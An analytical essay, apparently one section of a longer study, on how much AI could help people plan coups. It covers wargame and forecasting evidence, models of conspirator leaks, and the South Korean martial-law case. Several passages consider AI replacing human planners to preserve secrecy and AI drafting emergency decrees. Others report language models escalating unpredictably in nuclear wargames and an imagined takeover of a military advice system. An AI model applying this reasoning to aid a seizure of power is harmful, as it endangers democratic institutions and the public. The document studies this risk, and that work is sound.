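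Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They describe one team and one class, without comparing them to similar groups without AI. GPT-4o is also far behind the models of late 2026, and some of the trouble may have been specific to Donovan. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, criticize Donovan's weakness in computation and spatial reasoning and identify procurement problems that hinder improvement.

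### How much newer models could change

A newer model can bring up Taiwan without a user mentioning it first. It can generate questions about its users' assumptions and what they have left out. It can also revise a plan as events unfold and draw on accounts of far more coups than any officer has lived through. These abilities would all help, though probably not equally.

Good questions can bring out some tacit knowledge. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers who asked them about particular cases identified a range of cues, some new to the medical literature, and used them to train other nurses. An AI system might question a colonel about fellow officers in the same way. But the nurses had seen many infants and learned which ones were ill, whereas a colonel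 has rarely had the chance to check beliefs about who would join a coup, so the colonel's answers might be clear but mistaken.

Revising a plan helps only if reports come in and new orders go out, which the Turkish plotters of 2016 couldn't count on.

Reading about more cases also has limits. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters recognize between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. By the standard count, there have been fewer than 500 coup attempts since 1950, and many of the important conversations were never recorded. The comparison is a little unfair, since a single coup involves many decisions and other political crises offer related lessons. But even a complete record would help only if it contained reliable signs of what people were going to do.

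To measure how much newer models close the gap, researchers could give the same planning problem to experienced officers without AI and to novices with it. Some groups of each would work under exercise conditions, with obedient forces, shared data and rehearsals. Others would get one attempt, with no rehearsal and no information except what they learned in conversation. They would depend on role-players who hid their loyalties and changed them based on what they expected the other role-players to do. The problem could be a contested vote on a company's board, which involves hidden loyalties, as a coup does, but wouldn't leave anyone with a dangerous plan.

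The important figure would be how much more the AI-assisted groups lost by moving from one set of conditions to the other:

extra loss = (AI groups' exercise score − AI groups' plot score) − (officers' exercise score − officers' plot score)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers succeed 70% of the time in the exercise and 40% in the plot, while AI-assisted novices fall from 75% to 25%. The officers lose 30 percentage points and the novices lose 50, so the novices' extra loss is 20 points. If that was the result with GPT-4o and the extra loss was only 5 points with a current model, the newer model would have removed most of it. Testing novices without AI as well would show how much of the loss came from inexperience.

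On 3 February 2026 the War College tried a different kind of test, a mock oral examination of an AI system on subjects such as alliance strategy and military culture. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College* argues for more tests based on dialogue, in which an examiner can follow up a weak answer. Such an examination could show whether a model asks sensible questions. It could show whether the model can work out whom to believe only if the examiners also play people who lie or haven't made up their minds.

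Role-players would not face prison or death for backing the losing side, so they would probably commit more readily than real officers. That would inflate every group's scores under plot conditions, but comparisons between groups would still be useful if the inflation was about the same for each.

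## Predicting how officials, soldiers and the public would respond

A plan for a coup depends on guesses about what people who did not help write it will do, such as whether a minister will resign or a battalion will stay in its barracks. These guesses are hard partly because plotters lack information, but even a forecaster who knew exactly what every officer wanted could not always predict what they would do.

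### Why knowing what officers want isn't enough

Suppose an officer gains b by joining a coup that succeeds and loses c by joining one that fails, while staying out brings neither gain nor loss. If the officer thinks the chance of success is p, joining is worth on average

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero only if p is greater than c/(b + c). If success brings a promotion worth 1 and failure brings a punishment three times as large, then b = 1 and c = 3, and the officer joins only if the chance of success is above 75%.

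Suppose an army consists entirely of such officers, and the coup's chance of success equals the share of them who join. If they all expect everyone else to join, success looks almost certain, so they all join. If they all expect everyone else to stay out, success looks hopeless, so nobody joins. Both outcomes are stable, because the officers' expectations prove correct and none of them could do better by acting differently alone. The tipping point is 75%, so nobody will join if the officers expect 74% of the army to join, and everybody will if they expect 76%.

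The officers have the same motives in both cases. A perfect survey of their preferences would reveal b and c, but not whether everyone would join the coup and it would succeed, or no one would and it would fail. Singh's theory that expectations decide coups therefore also explains why coups are hard to predict.

In a real coup, successful plotters may also punish officers who stayed neutral. If that punishment is a loss of d, the threshold falls to c/(b + c + d), which is 60% when d = 1. The threshold rises again if the government rewards officers for staying loyal. These changes move the tipping point but leave both stable outcomes in place.

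A forecast can also change what it predicts. If all the officers read and believed an AI forecast that the coup had a 90% chance of success, they would all join, and the forecast would appear accurate. A forecast of 10% would appear just as accurate, because they would stay out. Forethought's imagined takeover of a military advice system would work this way. A forecast that only the plotters see has no such effect, so its accuracy depends on correctly judging what the officers already expect.

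### Opinions that people hide

Forecasters rarely know people's real preferences. The economist Timur Kuran pointed out that people who risk punishment for opposing a government often claim to support it. Kuran called this preference falsification and used it to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. Many people privately wanted the governments gone but could see only each other's public loyalty.

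Hidden preferences matter most when people differ in how many others must act before they will. Suppose one of ten battalion commanders will join a coup unprompted, a second will join once one other has, a third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for all nine. The first commander's move brings in the second, then the third, until all ten have joined. If the second commander is slightly more cautious and waits for two others, only the first joins.

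Ten battalions join in the first army and only one in the second, even though the average commander waits for 4.5 others in the first and 4.6 in the second. No survey could reliably detect so small a difference, especially if the commanders had reason to lie.

An AI system learns about a country largely from what people there say and write in public. Where criticism is dangerous, that record overstates support for the government, and reading more of it doesn't correct the error. Conversations with plotters can overstate support for the coup, because an officer who thinks it might win has a reason to sound friendly without promising anything.

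### AI imitations of ordinary people

Researchers have tried to predict individuals' answers by having a language model imitate them. The best-known attempt is Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for two hours each, and a model then used the interviews to answer new questions as each person would. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the simulations in the first version reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

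A revised version from November 2026 gives the underlying figures. Simulations that used both interviews and earlier survey answers got 72.8% of the answers right, compared with 60.4% for simulations that used only demographic facts. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Hours of honest self-description therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic simulations and people's own consistency.

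The extra information did not improve predictions of economic choices with real incentives. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) compares several such projects on a scale where 1 means that a simulation matches a person's responses as well as the person matches their own responses two weeks later. Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations scored 0.83 on the social survey but only 0.66 on economic games. This is discouraging for predicting how officers would act in a coup, when they would be risking their careers and possibly their lives.

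Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got even less favorable results in an independent test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies and compared people's answers with their twins' on 164 measures, from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is perfect, but random answers scored 0.629. Simulations that used only demographic facts scored 0.746, so the additional personal detail barely improved average accuracy.

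Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the real person's. Peng and colleagues also tested whether twins could tell who would answer higher or lower than other people, and found an average correlation of only 0.20, about the same as between height and intelligence. Detailed personal data helped somewhat, since twins given only demographic facts reached 0.145. But a correlation of 0.20 would be a poor guide for a plotter who needs to know which colonels would join.

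The twins also varied less than real people, reflected stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, showed ideological bias and behaved too rationally. The lack of variety would be especially harmful in the ten-commander example, where the outcome depended on the boldest two. A simulation that gave all ten the average level of caution would predict that nobody moves, which is wrong for both armies.

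Better methods have reduced some of these distortions. In Park and colleagues' 2026 results, interviews and surveys together closed about half of the typical gap between demographic simulations and real people. A model trained further on other participants' answers to the same questions closed 69% of it. Neither approach made the simulations less hyper-rational in economic games. The second approach would also be hard to apply to a coup, because it would need truthful answers from many officers about whether they would join one.

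### AI playing leaders in a crisis

In a wargame, a model can play a president or a cabinet instead of an ordinary citizen. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, with similar teams simulated by three OpenAI models. All the teams faced a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, matched the experts on only 10 and 9 actions.

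Lamparth and colleagues also varied the players' described personalities, but this made no significant difference to the results, even when the players were all pacifists or all "aggressive sociopaths". When the models wrote out the players' discussions, the players stayed in what the researchers call "farcical harmony". A simulated junta with the same fault would agree on everything, so its user would learn nothing about which member might defect.

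*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, with business students who had played countries, companies or agencies in four crisis simulations. Each team of students chose one economic, one security and one political action per round from a fixed menu. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, after events had begun to diverge, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%.

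The menus had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students' choices between 17% and 33% of the time. By the second round, the models did hardly better than chance. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the models understood the crises badly, because only one team of students played each role and nobody knows how often a second team would have agreed with the first. If people in the same position often choose differently, no planner, human or AI, could predict them well. Agreement was highest in a simulated wildfire, where everyone broadly wanted the same thing, and lowest in a dispute over the Arctic.

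In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied prediction more directly. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

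The forecasts were often good. On a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The models noticed bluffing and adjusted to a rival's reputation. These results offer plenty of support for the argument that AI can anticipate an opponent.

But the models sometimes failed badly just when a forecast mattered most. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight because it escalated sharply when it was about to lose, while its rivals kept predicting restraint based on its earlier behavior. In one 12-turn game, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat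 and won. In another game, Gemini noted in its reasoning that the rival's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast that the rival would hold back.

A coup creates the same kind of deadline. A government that has backed down for years may fight once soldiers surround the palace, and a cautious general may take a side when he can no longer stay neutral. Their past behavior is the best available evidence of how they will act, but it comes mostly from times when much less was at stake.

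The models in Payne's games also never chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, even when they were losing. Real leaders sometimes give in. Turkey's prime minister resigned within hours of the generals' memorandum in 1971, and Marcello Caetano surrendered in Lisbon in 1974 after an afternoon under siege. A simulation with this bias would have predicted that both would hold out.

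Other wargames have had similar results. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models played through a 14-day crisis, and all were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the cause is the models' training data. Published work on nuclear strategy contains a lot about threats and resolve but little about how to accept defeat. Governments exaggerate their willingness to fight so that their threats are believable, while officials voice their doubts in private. The published record of coups could be skewed in the same way, because newspapers report speeches of defiance but usually not a minister's phone call asking for safe passage.

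Panda and Reddie also make the broader objection that a wargame between models produces data about models, not people. This is true of Payne's tournament, in which the models were predicting one another. The objection applies less to the two studies with human players, which are also the ones where the models' imitation of people looks weakest.

Feeding an AI system its own output can make its predictions look more accurate than they are. In the staff-college exercise in which AI stood in for a corps headquarters, Small Wars Journal reports that by the third day the system was projecting the enemy's order of march and objectives five days ahead. The same system was writing the updates on what the enemy was doing, so it was partly predicting its own output.

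### Forecasting coups and other political events

Predicting whether a coup will happen is a separate problem from predicting how people will react to one. Statistical models can identify high-risk countries but not dates, and because coups are rare, even a very good model is of limited use. Suppose attempts occur in 2% of country-years, and a model flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In 1,000 country-years, it would give 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so about one warning in seven would be right.

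Because coup attempts are rare, a useless forecaster can also look excellent. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave every country a 0% chance of a coup attempt every year would score 0.02. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best model scored 0.101 on the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, and that superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) scored 0.081. The benchmark's questions were much less one-sided, so comparing the scores doesn't show who is better at predicting coups.

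AI systems have since matched or nearly matched the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. Seventeen systems were also ahead on a preliminary ranking for questions generated from data series, such as ACLED's records of political violence.

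The superforecasters' predictions in that comparison date from 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the answer.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by having a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

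| Season | AI team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from zero. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) also reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot last summer, down from nine in the spring. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with an AI forecasting company, and in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he says he thinks the models are close.

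This is strong evidence that AI can forecast public events about as well as anyone, but someone planning to seize power would need to forecast how people would respond to a secret plot. According to Metaculus, typical questions in the spring tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. News reports and past data are relevant to both questions, and neither involves a hidden conspiracy. The AI team did better than the professionals on numerical questions and slightly worse on yes-or-no ones, though the samples were small.

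Some of the AI forecasters' success may come from copying other forecasts. ForecastBench supplies the current market price with many of its market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had clearly beaten it. The superforecasters' median came close but didn't clearly beat it either. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that an AI system as accurate as superforecasters on ForecastBench still trailed busy prediction markets. Combining its forecasts with the market's was better than using the market alone, so AI does contribute something of its own. But there is no prediction market on whether a particular brigade will obey a secret order, so an AI would have to forecast that without a market price.

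The habits that win forecasting tournaments could make bots worse at predicting coups. Metaculus runs its own bots with a standard prompt that advises them to "put extra weight on the status quo outcome", since the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice on average, but a bot that followed it strictly would underestimate the chance of nearly every coup that succeeded, because the rule discounts sudden changes.

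Matching the best human forecasters also means less where people forecast badly. Portugal's secret police chief saw no danger hours before the 1974 coup.

### What a planner could and couldn't predict

Formal procedures are the most predictable part of a response, because constitutions and laws are public and an AI system can read them all. It can work out who succeeds a president who resigns, how many votes parliament needs, or which aid a foreign government must suspend. It can also guess reasonably well how legislators would vote on an ordinary bill. *PoliticalSim* (2026) describes an earlier system in which a language model plays each legislator, using a Wikipedia profile, the interests of the district and party, and the influence of leading colleagues.

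Even these predictions are less reliable during a coup. South Korea's constitution allows parliament to vote to lift martial law, as it did in December 2024, but no one could tell from the text whether enough members would reach the chamber. Officials may also refuse to follow procedure. In Berlin in 1920, many government clerks refused to recognize Kapp, though their job was to take instructions from the chancellor's office.

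Some people are predictable because they have already taken a side. The Brazilian plotters correctly identified the generals who were holding out against them. A commander who has refused in front of colleagues would find it hard to change sides, and an AI system handles evidence like past statements well. But a general who intends to refuse may keep quiet until the night of the coup.

Crowds and hesitant units are the hardest to predict, because each person acts on what they see others doing. The crowds in Tehran in 1953 surprised even the CIA's man there, and many Turkish officers in 1960 joined only once the coup was winning. An AI system with good reports could probably recognize such a shift once it had begun, because people's actions would by then reveal what they expected. But the plotters have to decide whether to start before then, when the most accurate forecast for the ten commanders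 would be that somewhere between one and ten of them will join.

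## Planning, secrecy and the number of people who know

Plotters could improve their guesses about other officers by asking more of them, but anyone they ask might report the plot. Planning involves the same problem, which Koch's history of the 1953 coup in Iran discusses in an appendix that the CIA released in 2017. Koch writes that preparation has to balance "fully informed decisionmaking", which requires everybody with relevant knowledge to take part from the start, against strict secrecy, which requires involving as few people as possible. A good operation therefore accepts some ignorance and some risk of exposure.

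### The analysts who didn't know

In planning the 1953 coup in Iran, the CIA valued secrecy far more than its own analysts' knowledge. Koch found no evidence that the division planning the coup ever consulted either of the agency's two analytical offices. One of them, the Office of Current Intelligence, kept the president informed about daily events abroad. Its analysts didn't know about the operation, so they wrote that Mossadeq had defeated many plots before and that there was no reason to expect anything different.

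The day before the coup began, someone phoned one of the analysts to say that a covert action was imminent and that the analysts were saying "there's no chance that it'll work". They got a briefing only after that call. The analyst later told Koch that if they had known earlier, they would have worded their reports differently, or perhaps kept quiet until it was over.

Keeping the analysts out clearly made their reports worse, but it is harder to show that it harmed the operation. The president and the secretary of state went ahead despite the gloomy forecasts, and Koch accepts that there is a strong case that the exclusion hardly mattered. But analysts might have made the planners spell out their assumptions, including that the army would go along. Siegel thinks closer cooperation could have made the operation depend less on luck.

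Koch also suggests that informed analysts would have been more likely to see that the coup might succeed. They might then have forecast the first attempt less accurately, since it failed, much as Mossadeq's record suggested it would.

The planners left the analysts out because they suspected that people who worked openly for the CIA would talk, but they may also have worried that analysts would challenge their authority. Meanwhile, they often asked State Department officials for advice. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, relied on personal acquaintances such as Max Thornburg, an oil consultant who sat in on several meetings and drafted papers for the agency. So the CIA could tolerate a few more people knowing, as long as its leaders already trusted them. Coup plotters probably choose their advisers in much the same way, and may end up with a group that is loyal but lacks expertise.

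### What an AI planner could add

An AI system could stand in for some of the people the CIA left out. It can draw on published knowledge of logistics, constitutional law, foreign policy and past coups, so a few plotters could get advice on these subjects without telling anyone else. They could also ask it to criticize the plan, which is risky to ask of an outsider. There is no direct evidence of how well this would work in a real plot, but officers in the staff-college trials found AI most helpful outside their own specialties, where a small group is likely to have gaps.

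Secret organizations usually limit the damage from leaks through compartmentalization, telling each participant only what their own task requires. Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) cites Fletcher Prouty, who saw plans divided up for this purpose as the liaison between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s. But people can't spot mistakes in parts of a plan they have never seen. An AI system that held the whole plan could check that the parts fit together, even if the people carrying them out knew little about one another's tasks.

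An AI system would help mainly with general knowledge. In 1957 the analyst who had received the telephone call moved to the CIA's clandestine side and found in its files a great deal of useful information that had never reached the agency's intelligence reports. An AI system in the analysts' position wouldn't have had that information either, unless somebody had given it the files.

### Counting the people who know

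Suppose each person who knows about a plot has the same probability, p, of giving it away before it begins, and that each person's behavior is independent of everyone else's. One person keeps the secret with probability 1 − p, so n people all keep it with probability

(1 − p)^n

The table uses an invented value of 0.03 for p and shows what happens if an AI system replaces five of the people who know.

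| People who know | Chance the secret holds | Chance with five fewer people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 86% |
| 20 | 54% | 63% |
| 50 | 22% | 25% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Removing five people always multiplies the chance of secrecy by about 1.16, which raises it by 12 percentage points for a group of ten but by less than one point for a group of a hundred. An AI planner therefore improves secrecy most in a small plot, where planners make up a large share of those who know.

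Many more people usually take part in a coup than plan it. Asia Business Daily's *Counterintelligence Group Chat* reports that South Korea's 2024 declaration of martial law mobilized 4,479 soldiers and police. Troops may learn of the operation only when their orders arrive, so n can be far smaller than the number who take part. But n includes any commander whose support the plotters need beforehand and every officer who heard their proposal and declined. An AI planner can't replace any of these people. In Portugal, it could hardly have reduced the number of planners, because Otelo wrote most of the plan himself and would have had to know it anyway.

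The gain in secrecy also depends on which five people the AI system replaces. Planners often belong to the core of a plot, so they may be less likely than others to talk. If five planners in the group of ten each had a 0.005 chance of leaking, replacing them would raise the chance of secrecy from 84% to 86%.

Specialists whom the plotters consult only for their expertise are probably less committed. If five plotters, each with the usual 0.03 chance of leaking, need advice from two specialists who each have a 0.1 chance, the secret holds 70% of the time. An AI system that made the specialists unnecessary would raise this to 86%, a much larger gain than replacing five loyal planners would bring. The CIA's covert planners seem to have seen the agency's analysts as this sort of specialist.

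### How likely are people to talk?

Nobody has measured p for coup plots. The best-known attempt to estimate it for conspiracies in general is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to show that hoaxes on the scale of a faked moon landing couldn't stay secret. Grimes defines p as each conspirator's chance of leaking per year. If N people know, the probability that the conspiracy comes out within t years is

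L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

With ten people and a p of 0.03, Grimes's formula gives a 77% chance of keeping the secret for a year, close to the simple model's 74%. With a hundred people it gives 39%, compared with 4.8% in the simple model. The formula was meant to show that large conspiracies fail, but it gives any secret a surprisingly high chance of surviving the first year. Because 1 − (1 − p)^N can never exceed 1, that chance is always at least 37%, even if a billion people know the secret.

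Grimes estimated p from three scandals: the internet surveillance by America's National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and misleading forensic evidence from the FBI. Grimes assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it came out. The estimates range from about 4 in a million to about 1 in 4,000 per person per year.

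These values are far too low for coups. Even at the highest, a hundred plotters would have a 98% chance of keeping their secret for a year, so governments would hardly ever discover a plot. The invented value of 0.03 is more than a hundred times the highest of them. Grimes intended the estimates to be as favorable to conspirators as possible, and notes that some fairly small conspiracies, such as Watergate, came out quickly.

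Critics attacked the model almost at once. Little Atoms, an online magazine, reported that several statisticians thought the mathematics was wrong. In the original version, the probability that a conspiracy had come out could fall as its members died, even though a secret that has come out cannot become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the equation for changing numbers of conspirators and said that the paper's conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number. A critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the values Grimes had put into the model "completely unsupportable".

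Hagen raises problems that a corrected equation doesn't solve. All three scandals came to light, and nobody can count the conspiracies that never did, so the sample may make secrets look harder to keep than they are. The headcounts are also doubtful. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees, though far fewer would have known about the program. Hagen quotes the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that people can take part in a conspiracy without realizing it. Counting too many people skews the estimate the other way, because it makes each person look better at keeping secrets.

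Hagen also points out that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they achieve their aim. This is especially true of a coup, which becomes public as soon as it starts. Coup plotters may need weeks of secrecy, whereas the people behind a faked moon landing would need it forever.

A leak doesn't always stop a coup. If each of the 197 Portuguese officers at the Cascais meeting had a 3% chance of giving the secret away, the group would have had about a 0.25% chance of keeping it. They may have been unusually discreet, but the government's failure to take warnings seriously probably helped them at least as much.

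Other features of coups make the model too optimistic about secrecy. It covers only leaks by insiders, but governments also search for plots. It also assumes that insiders leak independently, when an officer who thinks a colleague is about to confess has a good reason to confess first. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes's later restatement of the model, also treats leaks as equally likely at any time. In a coup, the risk may rise sharply near the end, when more people receive orders and those with doubts have to make up their minds. The major who warned Turkish intelligence in 2016 did so on the day the coup began.

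### One record of the whole plan

Using an AI system to keep the number of people down creates another way for a plot to be exposed. Compartmentalization protects a plot because no ordinary participant can reveal all of it, but an AI planner that checks how the parts fit together needs most of the plan. Its records may show what the plotters asked, when they asked it and how the plan changed. The company that runs the system may see those records, and investigators may obtain them.

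If q is the chance that the records expose the plot before it begins, the secret holds with probability

(1 − p)^n × (1 − q)

If five people each have a 3% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 14%. Replacing them with an AI system therefore improves secrecy only if q, the system's own chance of leaking, is below 14%, however many other people know. If the five are loyal planners with a 0.5% chance each, q has to be below about 2.5%.

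Written plans have always carried some of this risk. Spanish investigators found 504 pages in a colonel's car in 1982. Asia Business Daily reports that South Korean prosecutors obtained a counterintelligence unit's group chat containing instructions to arrest leading politicians. A chatbot's records can also include casual questions that an officer would never put in a formal plan.

South Korean investigators accused Lee Kwang-woo, who headed the bodyguards in the Presidential Security Service, of asking ChatGPT about martial law and the dissolution of the National Assembly on 3 December 2024. Gizmodo's *Investigators Say South Korean President's Bodyguard Asked ChatGPT About 'Martial Law' Hours Before Coup* (2025), which partly relies on the newspaper The Hankyoreh, reports that they put the time at 8:30 p.m., two hours before President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. If they are right,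 Lee may have known about the planned declaration. Lee's lawyer said that the investigators had made a mistake in their digital forensics and that Lee had asked after the declaration, when many South Koreans presumably had the same questions.

The accusation shows how much can depend on when a single question was asked, but not that Lee used ChatGPT to plan anything. Newspim (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Seoul court jailed Lee and two other former leaders of the service for obstructing Yoon's arrest. That was a separate matter from what Lee knew beforehand.

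A Chinese case exposed much more. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked for help with a covert online campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

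The status report named hashtags the campaign had used. OpenAI's investigators searched for them and found matching posts on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, many from accounts created in late October. The posts had attracted almost no attention. The user had also asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a much larger effort to silence critics of the Chinese government, which involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* quotes Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, as saying the operation "revealed a lot about China's strategy".

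Hundreds of people had worked on these operations, but one user gave OpenAI an overview of them while seeking help with prose. Most of the staff probably couldn't have revealed as much even if they had tried. However, much of the account rests on what the user typed, and people may exaggerate their achievements in status reports. OpenAI could confirm only some of the activity from public posts.

The user's records exposed the operation, but OpenAI published its findings about four months after the campaign against Takaichi began. Lee's alleged question also became public only after martial law had ended. A coup can be over within a day, so records like these can prevent one only if somebody recognizes what they show and warns the government before it starts. Once a coup has begun, they are mainly useful to prosecutors, and only if it fails.

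## Drafting emergency decrees and legal pretexts

A self-coup involves a good deal of legal writing. A president who intends to shut down parliament usually issues a decree that declares an emergency and claims constitutional authority. Language models are good at imitating official documents, so drafting such a decree is one of the planning tasks where AI could most easily replace a specialist.

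A legal pretext gives officials a reason to obey. The officer in the earlier example gained 1 from joining a coup that succeeded and lost 3 from joining one that failed, so he or she joined only if the chance of success was above 75%. Suppose a signed decree would let the officer argue afterwards that the orders had looked lawful, cutting the expected loss from a failed coup from 3 to 1. The threshold then falls to 50%. A decree also makes refusing riskier, because disobeying what looks like a lawful order is itself an offense.

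If an emergency decree is legally arguable, courts may leave it in force while they consider it. Judges generally rule only on cases that somebody brings, and in an emergency they often defer to the government because it knows more about the threat than they do.

*Autocratic Legalism* (2018), by the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, describes how elected leaders use their mandate, together with constitutional and legal change, to dismantle the checks on their own power. Hungary is the leading example. Viktor Orbán's party won 53% of the vote in 2010 but 68% of the seats, enough to rewrite the constitution without any other party's help. One new law lowered judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges at once. The European Union's top court ruled against the law in November 2012, but by then the government had replaced most of the judges it had removed.

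Much of this was formally lawful at the time, so most of it wouldn't count as a self-coup, which is illegal by definition. It also took years and many statutes. A president who declares martial law one evening needs a decree of only a few pages, but it has to work immediately.

### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, saying he aimed to eradicate "anti-state forces". The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had been impeaching senior officials and trying to cut the state budget. The country had last been under martial law more than forty years earlier.

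The martial law command then issued a proclamation that suspended political activity, put the media under its control and allowed arrests without warrants, according to CBS News' *Former South Korean President Yoon gets life sentence for rebellion*. The ban extended to parliament, although neither the constitution nor any statute authorized this. Troops and police went to seal off the National Assembly and the election commission. They also had orders to arrest leading politicians, including the speaker and the head of Yoon's own party.

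South Korea's constitution lets the National Assembly end martial law by vote. Enough members got through the blockade to hold one, and everyone present voted to lift the decree. Martial law ended about six hours after it began. The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, which South Korean law defines as starting a riot with the specific purpose of subverting the constitution. The decisive act was sending soldiers to stop parliament from working. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the court expressly declined to treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as an insurrection in itself, because doing so might deter a future president from acting against a real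 threat.

This reasoning limits how much a better decree could have helped Yoon. The trial court left some room for a president who misjudges an emergency, but no wording could have made it lawful to keep the members out of their chamber. Without the soldiers, the members would have voted the decree down.

Yoon says he declared martial law to warn the public about an opposition that had paralyzed the state, and that doing so was within a president's constitutional powers. The Constitutional Court had already rejected this defense, holding that wanting to warn citizens is not a legitimate ground for martial law.

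Prosecutors again asked for the death penalty in October, and the Seoul High Court will rule on the appeal on 26 January 2027, according to Yoon Min-sik (2026) in *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made*. At the last hearing, in November, former national police chief Cho Ji-ho told the judges he deeply regretted not actively opposing the orders.

### Two days or more than a year?

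The trial court found that the planning began only two days before the declaration and remarked that the preparation was sloppy. The special counsel, an independent prosecutor the government appointed for the case, says Yoon had been preparing since before October 2023.

The special counsel's main evidence is a notebook belonging to Noh Sang-won, a retired commander of military intelligence. Financial News' *Special Prosecutor on Insurrection* (2026) reports that it contains step-by-step plans for martial law and its aftermath, and notes on appointing generals and detaining particular politicians. The prosecutors compared it with actual appointments, including a reshuffle of senior officers in October 2023, and concluded that the plan was meticulous. The court replied that nobody could tell when Noh had written the notebook. This is a serious objection, because the match with the reshuffle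 is evidence of planning only if Noh wrote the notes beforehand.

Prosecutors also cite Yoon's remark to a general that he had wanted to move the troops before declaring martial law, "but everyone opposed it". They take this as proof that he planned the deployment in advance. If the objectors wanted a declaration first, the remark is also weak evidence that legal form matters to the people who have to carry out the orders, though the objectors may have had practical reasons.

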